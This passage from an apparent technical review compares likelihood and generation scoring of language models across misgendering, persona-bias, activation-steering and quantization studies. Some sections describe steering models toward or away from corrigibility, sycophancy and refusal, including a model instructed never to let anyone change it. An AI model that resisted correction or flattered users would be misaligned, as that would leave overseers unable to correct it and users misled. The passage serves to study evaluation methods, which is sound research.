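Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model refers to a person with the wrong pronoun, which can harm that person. The study took three existing datasets, each designed for either likelihood or generation scoring, and built a matching version for the other method.

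Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of short passages with a gap where a pronoun belongs. An earlier sentence declares or uses the person's pronoun. Likelihood scoring fills the gap with each candidate pronoun and picks the one that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity. For the generation version, the researchers cut the passage off before the gap and let the model continue. The third dataset, TANGO, was already a generation test, so the researchers made a likelihood version by blanking out the pronoun in the model's own continuation and scoring the alternatives.

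They tested two models each from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families on the pronouns he, she, they and xe. They ran the larger Mixtral in 4-bit form, so one of the six models was quantized. Each model wrote five 50-token continuations per passage, and they counted the first pronoun in each continuation as its answer. Likelihood scoring and generation scoring disagreed on 20.2% of instances overall and on 24.2% of those with xe.

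When a model is usually right under both readouts, the verdicts often match by chance, so the raw disagreement rate can make the readouts seem more consistent than they are. The researchers therefore computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated verdicts and 1 for identical ones. On MISGENDERED, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, so the likelihood verdict on a passage was almost useless for predicting the generation verdict. On TANGO, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that the models would be unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF. TANGO's higher correlation may also result partly from its design, since its gap sentences are the model's own text and the two verdicts aren't independent.

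The paper also derives how often the readouts should disagree. Let *p*\* be the pronoun that likelihood scoring picks, given the text on both sides of the gap. If the model's next word is a pronoun, the probability that it samples a different one is

δ = 1 − P(*p*\* | text before the gap) / Σ P(*p* | text before the gap),

where the sum runs over all pronouns that fit the grammar. The derivation treats each pronoun as a single token and assumes sampling with no tokens excluded.

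Suppose the probabilities before the gap are 0.30 for "she", 0.20 for "they" and 0.10 for the rest. If likelihood scoring picks "she", δ is 1 − 0.30/0.60, or 50%. If the words after the gap make it pick "they" instead, δ rises to 67%. These cases illustrate the paper's two sources of disagreement. Sampling doesn't always produce the most likely pronoun, and likelihood scoring uses later text that the model hasn't seen when it generates. δ is an upper limit on how often the verdicts conflict, because two different pronouns can both be wrong.

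Sampling alone could produce a disagreement rate of 20%. If a model uses the right pronoun 80% of the time and likelihood scoring always picks that pronoun, the readouts will disagree on 20% of samples. Two samples from that model would disagree with each other 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An evaluator who samples should compare the disagreement between readouts with the disagreement between repeated samples.

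Some of the 20.2% may also come from the automatic grader. The researchers annotated 2,400 continuations by hand and found that the first-pronoun rule missed wrong pronouns later in the text and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to someone else. It also passed any continuation without a pronoun, and Llama-3.1-70B often avoided pronouns for people who use xe. Neither automatic readout caught other forms of misgendering, such as insisting that a person with declared he/him pronouns is a girl. The design holds the text before the gap fixed, but it can't fully separate the effect of the readout from the effects of the later text and the grading rule.

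### Persona bias: a case where likelihood scoring was steadier

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a refugee, and checked whether their MMLU scores changed. They scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by both likelihood and generation, using the same prompts. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.013 under likelihood scoring and 0.020 under generation at a temperature of 0.1, so they concluded that generation scoring is noisier.

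*Look at the Text* found instead that written answers are usually more stable, but it tested different changes, including reordering the options. Reordering moves the correct answer to another letter, so any preference for a particular letter directly affects letter scoring, whereas adding a persona leaves the letters in place. The persona study also ran each generation only once and doesn't report how often the readouts agreed on individual questions, so we can't tell whether the extra variation was noise or a real effect of the personas on what the model writes.

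The choice of question mattered more than the readout in this study. In the main experiment, on four larger models, only 2 of 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference in MMLU scores after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference, though without that correction. An evaluator could find perfect agreement between readouts on MMLU and still miss the bias in salary advice.

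### Newer models

The Llama-2 results are from 2024, and newer models follow format instructions better. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest baseline disagreement between the two scoring methods. For each of 240 passages, they gave three Qwen3 models a reading question and a short note about the passage, with written reasoning switched off. Whenever a model's greedy reply contained a readable choice, that choice matched the one selected by likelihood scoring. If the methods disagreed on these prompts for a modified version of one of these models, an evaluator could almost always attribute the disagreement to the modification.

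The same models failed badly on a slightly more complicated prompt, which quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the models usually began by answering the quoted question. The median total probability of the permitted numbers was below 0.00000002 in all three models, yet likelihood scoring still returned a forecast. These forecasts were no better than chance at separating cases where the reader was right from cases where it was wrong (0.493 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the permitted numbers' median total probability rose above 0.999 and the forecast score rose to 0.615. Forecasts taken from the model's freely written reply scored lower than likelihood scoring with this opening,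 so generation scoring isn't always the better measure.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) defends first-position scores even when the model would have written "The answer is" first. It argues that the relative probabilities of the letters remain meaningful if the model is reasonably good at following instructions. Guo and colleagues found evidence for and against this. In their second test, they compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" to measure the models' confidence in their own trivia answers. The two words' combined probability had a median of at most 0.00000005, yet the comparison separated right from wrong answers well, with a score of 0.860. Very low probability for the permitted answers is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that their ranking is worthless.

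High probability for the letters doesn't prove agreement either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply starting "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid letter but the reply chooses C. The paper recommends prefilling the start of the model's reply, as Guo and colleagues did, but this doesn't always work. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, computed the exact probability that a model would reply with a valid number and nothing else. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled reply, that probability was below 0.0001.

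*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from ten open-weight models. It compared eight ways of obtaining an answer and checked the results against real people's responses. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between answers to differently worded and ordered option lists was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.32 when the reply began with "My answer is", and 0.76 for open-ended replies that the model then classified (1 is perfect agreement). Formatting instructions changed along with the readout method, and the study doesn't report how often two methods gave the same answer to the same question. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test of healthcare knowledge, likelihood scores were notably lower than generation scores, but the likelihood version also hid the competing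 options from the model.

Reasoning models are harder to score by likelihood because they write at length before they answer. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, so their likelihood score depended on text the model had just generated. Even at that position, the probability methods often returned invalid answers. Reading the first token of the entire reply would be even less informative. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions with tokens of different probability ranks. For the base version of Gemma 4 31B, 70.0% of solutions were correct with the most probable first token, compared with 55.3% with the twentieth most probable. The instruction-tuned version favored its top token much more strongly, but that preference no longer predicted which solutions would be correct.

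Nobody outside the developer can measure a baseline when a commercial service withholds probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could compare likelihood scoring with generation scoring on open models and partly on GPT-4o, but not on the reasoning model o3-mini.

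## Experiments on steered models

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that much of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions. An evaluator adds a vector, sees that the letter of the intended answer has become more probable, and concludes that the vector controls a behavior such as refusal or honesty. When researchers let steered models write their own answers, this conclusion holds for some behaviors and fails for others. In one set of experiments, the vector mostly favored a particular letter rather than the behavior it was meant to control.

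### Contrastive activation addition

Most of these experiments use a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method starts with questions that have two options, one of which shows the behavior being studied. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, a question might be whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse.

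The researchers write out each question twice, once with each letter at the end. They run the model on both versions and record its activations at the position of the letter, in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over all *N* questions:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*pᵢ*, *cᵢ*⁺) − *a*(*pᵢ*, *cᵢ*⁻)]

Here *a*(*p*, *c*) stands for the activations after prompt *p* and letter *c*, *c*⁺ is the letter that shows the behavior, and *c*⁻ is the other letter. Steering adds α*v* to the activations of the same layer at every position after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier α should produce more of the behavior and a negative one less.

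The two versions of a question differ only in the last letter, so everything else about the question cancels out. What remains includes the difference between choosing the behavior and rejecting it, but also the difference between having just read "A" and having just read "B". If these two differences simply add up, and A stands for the behavior in a share *s* of the questions, then

*v* = (behavior difference) + (2*s* − 1) × (A − B).

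The letter term is zero when each letter stands for the behavior equally often. When A always stands for the behavior, the full letter term remains, and the vector can improve the score just by making A more likely. A test that uses the same lettering can't detect this.

Panickssery and colleagues used balanced questions, so the letter term should have largely canceled in their vectors. Their plots of the activations showed separation by letter in every dataset. Separation by behavior appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. They steered the 7B model at layer 13 of 32, just after that point.

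"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 Chat with 50 new multiple-choice questions each. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the probability started at 0.63 and fell slightly in both directions, to 0.60 and 0.56. Yet GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers to open-ended questions moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviors, so the two scores disagreed on sycophancy.

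### Letter effects in balanced data

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that balancing the letters doesn't solve the whole problem. They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and assigned the letters at random when they built each vector. For every question, they multiplied the vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the behavior's letter minus the logit of the other letter at each value. The slope of a line fitted to these points is the question's "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behavior's letter.

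In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. The slope also depended on which letter stood for the behavior, and the favored letter varied by dataset. Corrigibility was easier to steer when the corrigible answer was B, and self-awareness when the self-aware answer was A. So a vector can contain no letter term on average and still work better for one letter than for the other. A mean score over a balanced test hides both problems because it averages the questions that move the wrong way with the rest. Tan and colleagues scored only logits, so their results don't show how often a steered model would write the wrong answer.

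### Moving the labels to other letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector's effect follows a letter or the letter's meaning. They kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for.

Their main questions came from NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The team subtracted the activations for one such situation from those for the other and averaged the differences over up to 2,048 pairs. They recorded the activations at the last position before the answer, where the model is about to name a letter. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so averaging did not cancel the letter term.

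For the test, they reassigned the three labels in all five other possible ways. For a vector built to move answers from taboo to expected, the letter effect is the change that steering causes in log P(C) − log P(A), whatever C and A now mean. The meaning effect is the change in log P(letter now meaning expected) − log P(letter now meaning taboo). They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length from both measures. The results below are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three vectors per model (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected).

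| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original lettering, steering multiplied the odds of the target letter by about 100 (*e*^4.63), which evaluators would have counted as a success. After the reassignment, steering still multiplied the odds of the original letters by 20 to 62. The odds of the intended meaning rose almost ninefold in the best case and fell by more than half in the worst.

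If a vector carried only the letter, and the third letter's log-probability stayed midway between the other two, the average meaning effect would be zero when two labels are swapped and minus half the letter effect when all three labels move. The measured values are all somewhat higher, so the vectors seem to carry some meaning, but much less than the original test suggested.

Gao and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The unsteered models performed above chance under every lettering, so they could follow the new labels. The letter effect also remained larger than the meaning effect on the 309 pairs that a model answered correctly under all six letterings. The team then shuffled the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The vectors' effect depended more on the symbol's place in its series (C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page. The effect was much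 weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To locate the letter effect inside the vector, the team computed which small changes to the activations most quickly raise one letter's logit over another's. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of this sensitivity. The team then split each vector into a part that lies within these directions and a remainder at right angles to them:

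*v* = *v*∥ + *v*⊥, with |*v*∥|² + |*v*⊥|² = |*v*|².

The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but steering with it alone produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Steering with the remainder, which had the other 84.6%, produced 1.0%.

The remainder of the vector raised the probability margin for the intended meaning by only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, so it was not the behavior vector the researchers had wanted. Building the vector from activations recorded before the model had seen the question and its options reduced the letter effect by 98.3%, but the meaning effect stayed close to zero.

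A better remedy was to build one vector under each of the six letterings and average them. This reduced the letter effect relative to the meaning effect in all four models, and meaning dominated in every model except Mistral. On the original lettering, the averaged vector had a much smaller effect than the first vector (1.26 against 4.62), but it had a larger effect when the team scored the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters (3.91 against 2.85). A team that compared the two vectors only by letter scoring on the original lettering would have kept the first, which mostly affects letters rather than meaning.

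### Exceptions to the letter effect

Not every model or task showed this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter when the symbols and the order of the options also varied (2.20 versus 1.55). It also followed the meaning more on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, while the other three models followed the letter on that task.

On Social Chemistry 101, which rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. This difference from NormBank may come from the choice of layers rather than the task, because the team steered three of the four models at earlier layers on Social Chemistry 101. On NormBank, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the letter effect halfway through the layers, and the letter effect dominated only in later layers. The main experiment used layers about three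 quarters of the way through.

This affects how far we can generalize, because Panickssery and colleagues steered before the halfway point. The NormBank experiment used a fixed lettering and a late layer, both of which favor letter-following. It shows that a large gain in letter probabilities can come mostly from a preference for a letter rather than for the answer it labels, but not how many published gains are of this kind. The one direct check on published vectors is reassuring. Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the test questions for Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination and refusal vectors, and the effect on the intended answer stayed at 94% to 110% of its original size.

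### Published vectors in written answers

Even a vector that follows the meaning of the options may not change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They measured the log-probabilities of the option letters and collected the models' answers to open questions. Three judge models rated 918 answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behavior. On 180 of these answers, the judges' combined ratings had a correlation of 0.927 with ratings by people who didn't know which answers came from a steered model.

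| Behavior | Change in letter margin, 7B | Change in letter margin, 13B | Change in judged score, 7B | Change in judged score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 | 3.81 | 0.29 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 | 3.76 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | 1.74 | 0.49 |

The refusal vector pushed models strongly toward the refusing option on multiple-choice questions but had no measurable effect on the written answers, which changed by −0.13 points on average. The sycophancy vector lowered the letter margin by 0.48 on average but made the written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic. An evaluator who used only letter scoring would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector. Hallucination increased on both scores, although the 7B model's written answers hardly changed.

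Some of this disagreement may have little to do with the readout. The refusal vector changed one of the three judges' scores by exactly zero, with no uncertainty around that figure. This would happen if Llama 2 already refused every open question, leaving no room for an increase. The sycophancy questions also differed in content, because Panickssery and colleagues wrote new open questions for sycophancy to cover a wider range of situations, whereas for most behaviors they had deleted the options from multiple-choice questions. Finally, following the original protocol, the steering multiplier was 1 for the letters and 2 for the written answers. The stronger steering may have contributed to the rise in sycophancy, but it makes the lack of any change in refusal more striking.

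### The same settings on both tests

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) removed the difference in strength by using the same vector, layer and multiplier for both tests. Raj tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same seven behaviors as Panickssery and colleagues.

Raj built the vectors on one set of questions, chose the layer and multiplier on a second set, and then tested them unchanged on a third. The behavioral score was the probability of the answer matching the behavior, divided by the total probability of the two options. A multiplier also had to keep losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

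This procedure produced 109 interventions. Their gains on the second and third sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the average gain was almost the same on both (0.125 and 0.124), so the gains weren't an accident of the questions Raj used to choose the settings. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gains came from the vectors' learned directions. But both sets consist of two-option questions scored by probability, so the correlation doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to open answers.

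Raj gave the models 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviors (sycophancy, refusal and hallucination), using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 4 without being shown which condition it came from.

| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
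| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy followed the steering in both directions. The vectors could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination rose by the same amount whichever way Raj steered.

The sycophancy result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues. In a side experiment, Raj built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and questions about language research. In all four models, steering toward sycophancy raised the probability of the sycophantic option by at most 0.03 on new questions of the same kind. Letter scoring missed most of an effect that was visible in the written answers. All the settings came from two-option questions, so this is evidence against the prediction that an intervention will look more effective on the readout its designers used. The refusal and hallucination results fit the prediction better.

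The hallucination vectors did transfer to multiple-choice questions that weren't used to make them. On 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, they moved the probabilities the intended way in seven of eight conditions, so new content was not the main obstacle. The judge may partly explain the results on open answers, because strong steering often produces broken text and, as Hundia and colleagues warn, a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. That could raise the score when steering in either direction. Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones.

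One of Raj's examples also shows how the start of a reply can be misleading. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, a Llama 3.1 model steered away from refusal first wrote that it couldn't provide that information, then gave tips on reducing a tax bill. A score based on the first few tokens would have counted this reply as a refusal. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it isn't evidence of how common such replies are.

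### Answers that never ended

Raj reran every answer that reached the initial limit of 2,056 tokens, this time with a limit of 4,096. Twelve answers from steered models still hadn't ended, all from Llama 3.1. Seven were among the 24 answers steered away from refusal, and five were among the 24 steered toward hallucination.

Letter scoring can't detect this failure, because the evaluator reads the model's probabilities at a single position. In Raj's setup, the vector has acted on only one position of the reply by then. In a long written answer, the vector acts at every position, and the model continues from tokens the vector has already affected. Steering that is harmless for a one-letter answer may therefore cause harm over a thousand tokens.

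Raj excluded these 12 questions from the judging in all three conditions, which keeps the comparisons paired. The Llama 3.1 scores therefore leave out the questions where steering did the most visible damage.

The capability tests show a similar contrast. Of the 55 interventions chosen under the 3-point limit, 44 stayed within it on new questions from the three protected benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model answers by writing out a solution, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. We can't attribute the whole GSM8K drop to the readout, because GSM8K also tests a different skill and, with only 64 questions, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. An evaluator who used only the protected benchmarks would still have missed the loss.

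### Whether rankings of steering methods carry over

The two scores agree better on which steering method is best than on the size of an effect. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four ways to compute a steering vector from the same kind of contrasting pairs. One was the mean difference between paired activations, which contrastive activation addition uses. Two others took the direction of greatest variation, one among the differences and the other among the activations themselves. The fourth trained a classifier to separate the two groups of activations and used its weights.

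They proved that the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between the shifted negative examples and their positive counterparts. Because this result is about activations, they also tested the methods on seven behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, always steering at layer 13. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference ranked first for all seven behaviors. On open questions, with answers rated by GPT-4, it ranked first for four and second to the classifier for the other three. The rankings were broadly similar, so choosing the mean difference based on the multiple-choice results would have been reasonable.

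The sizes of the effects carried over less well from letter probabilities to open answers. For corrigibility, the mean difference moved the average letter probability from 24% to 86%, a wider range than the classifier's 37% to 79%. But in open answers, the classifier produced the larger gap between steering toward and away from corrigibility, 7.58 points compared with 2.28 for the mean difference.

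For refusal, the mean difference ranked first, but the model's open answers scored 10 out of 10 when Im and Li used it to steer toward refusal and 9.6 when they used it to steer away. The two variation-based methods scored around 4.5 in both directions, so the questions alone didn't force the model to refuse. The mean difference vector seems to have made the model refuse, or appear to refuse, whichever way they applied it, so a good rank doesn't prove that a vector controls the behavior.

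Im and Li also computed new vectors for the open questions, from pairs of complete answers. Their experiment shows that a method that works well on one test tends to work well on the other, but it can't show how a vector built from letters affects free text. Gao and colleagues and Raj tested that effect, so their less favorable results don't contradict the ranking.

Hundia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three newer models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When they built vectors from the models' own written answers and chose the layer and strength by judged score, steering changed open answers a great deal. Gemma's hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. Raj's weak results on open answers may therefore come partly from building the vectors on letters, although the models, questions and judges also differ.

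They also tested two shortcuts, only one of which worked reliably on open answers. The first was a measure of how well the training activations separate, which takes little compute and identified good layers for both multiple choice and open answers. Averaging activations over the response tokens gave the most reliable vectors for open answers, and the best of the top three layers then recovered a median of 100% of the possible gain. The second shortcut used a steered answer's position along the vector to tell whether it showed the behavior. This worked almost perfectly on multiple choice for three of the five behaviors, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00, but was inconsistent across behaviors and models on open answers.

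### Question format and readout usually change together

Steering research has been moving toward scoring models on their written answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only a judge model's ratings of open responses to score how well 23 methods express a target concept. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses judged answers for its main results and adds a letter test as a check. Neither approach explains why likelihood and generation scores disagree, because switching from letter probabilities to open answers changes both the question format and how the answer is read from the model.

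In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let anyone change it, then steered it toward corrigibility. When they asked the model to authorize a more formal tone and gave it two lettered options, it wrote that it agreed. When they asked the same question without the options, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. Both answers were generated text, so the difference came from the question's format alone.

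Their other example kept the same format but changed how the answer was measured. They steered the model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked whether it would prefer a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer "the latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the point where the model wrote "latter", that word and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words at that point favored the short term. The steering had changed the probabilities, although the generated answer didn't show it, and another random draw could easily have produced a myopic answer.

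Each demonstration rests on a single sampled answer, so neither gives a rate. The table compares them with the larger studies.

| Comparison | First score | Second score | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Letter probabilities | Judged open answers | Format and readout |
| Gao and colleagues, published vectors | Letter log-probabilities | Judged open answers | Format, readout and strength |
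| Raj | Probabilities of two options | Judged open answers | Format and readout |
| Im and Li | Letter probabilities | Judged open answers | Format, readout, strength and the vector itself |
| Pres and colleagues, corrigibility | Text written with options listed | Text written without options | Format |
| Pres and colleagues, myopia | Next-word probabilities | Written text | Readout |

Pres and colleagues also proposed scoring answers to open questions by their likelihood. For 50 questions per behavior, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behavior and one that didn't, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. The corrigibility vector made the non-corrigible answers less likely, as intended, but it also made the corrigible ones slightly less likely. The myopia vector likewise made both of its kinds of answer less likely. Comparing the two answers only with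 each other would have shown the relative gain but not that both had become less likely. The researchers concluded that these interventions work less well than earlier reports had suggested. Because GPT-4 wrote the answers, some may be texts that Llama 2 would never produce, and changes in their likelihood may be a poor guide to what it does produce.

None of the larger comparisons in the table takes likelihood and generation scores from the same lettered questions, with and without steering, so none isolates the effect of the scoring method. A test that did so should also record the total probability the model gives to the listed letters, which the scores used by Raj and by Tan and colleagues leave out.

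## Experiments on quantized models

Quantization, unlike steering, is meant to preserve a model's behavior. Averages such as perplexity and accuracy often show little change even when the quantized model answers one question in ten differently.

### How rounding changes probabilities

Uniform quantization rounds weights to evenly spaced values. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest scheme, in which the step size is the largest absolute value in a set of weights divided by 2^(*N*−1) − 1 for *N* bits. If the largest absolute value is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.10, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.342. Better schemes use a separate step for each small group of weights, so that one large weight makes the rounding coarser only within its own group.

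The rounding errors of billions of weights add up to small shifts in the logits, which make some tokens more probable and others less. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, plotted these shifts for every token of a Wikipedia text and found them roughly symmetric around zero. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so upward and downward shifts cancel. To illustrate this, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares the original probabilities *P* with the new ones *Q* at each position:

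D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) log [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)]

The sum runs over all tokens *t* in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | Share of the text's tokens that are the model's top choice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 |
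| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 |

The noise would raise perplexity rather than leave it constant, because probabilities must sum to one. Rescaling the noisy values so that they do lowers the expected log-probability of every token by the KL divergence, and perplexity would rise to about 7.0 in the second row and 37 in the third. For small errors, however, perplexity stays nearly constant. If the noise is independent for each token and has standard deviation σ, the average log-probability falls by at most σ²/2. Noise of 0.1 nats typically changes a token's probability by around 10%, but it raises perplexity by no more than 0.5%. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy for quantization, and the experiments on refusal below show where the analogy fails.

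### Flips on multiple-choice tests

Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven likelihood-scored benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The table shows their MMLU results for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models.

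| Scheme | Accuracy change, 7B (points) | Flips, 7B | Accuracy change, 70B (points) | Flips, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

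SmoothQuant at 8 bits, which also rounds the activations, changed more of the 7B model's answers than any 4-bit scheme, so the number of bits doesn't determine the damage. The flip rate excludes switches from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the 13.6% to 20.9%.

The flips cancel even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. This is because a small error can swap the top two options when the margin between their probabilities is small. In the original 70B model, that margin averaged 0.758 on questions it answered correctly and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change.

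For this model under the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme, we can reconstruct the counts per 1,000 questions. The original model answers about 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. Quantization changes 32 of the right answers (5.0%) and 49 of the wrong ones (13.2%). About half of those 49 become right, more than the third we'd expect by chance, because the right answer is often the original model's second choice. The model loses 32 right answers and gains 24, so accuracy falls by only 0.8 points even though 56 answers switch between right and wrong.

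Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as a formula:

new score = old score + volume × (2*f* − 1) / *N*

The volume is the number of flips, *f* is the share of them that are improvements, and *N* is the number of questions. If *f* is one half, accuracy doesn't change, however many answers flip. In the example, *f* is about 0.43.

### Do flips predict worse writing?

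Flips and KL divergence measure almost the same thing, with a rank correlation of 0.981 across the models and schemes that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU. Both are calculated from probabilities on supplied answers, so this correlation doesn't show that either one predicts what a quantized model writes.

Quantization also flips answers between right and wrong when the model writes out answers to math problems. On GSM8K, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522% both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4% of its answers had flipped, 6.2% in each direction. Opposite flips cancel in an average score, whether it comes from likelihood scoring or generation scoring.

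Dutta and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. All the quantized versions of Yi-34B also scored below the original. Results for the smaller models were mixed, and one quantized version of the 13B model gained 0.35 points. Even the 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70B model lost 0.21 points, although only 0.26% of its MMLU answers flipped, so losses of that size may be grading noise. The larger losses are harder to dismiss as noise, and when Dutta and colleagues read the 70B model's answers themselves, they found that the 4-bit version often ignored instructions and rambled. But MT-Bench differs from MMLU in tasks and question format as well as readout, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

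Nikolić and colleagues ran a larger test on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They compared each version's KL divergence on Wikipedia text with its average score on benchmarks that mostly use generated output, such as code and math solutions. Across all versions, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers set the boundary of this group where the correlation stopped being significant, which partly explains the weak correlations within it.

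In one group of quantized models, divergence predicted how many answers flipped, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it poorly predicted the direction of the flips. An evaluator can therefore use a likelihood-based distance to detect that a quantized model answers differently, but not to judge whether its answers are worse.

### Rare words

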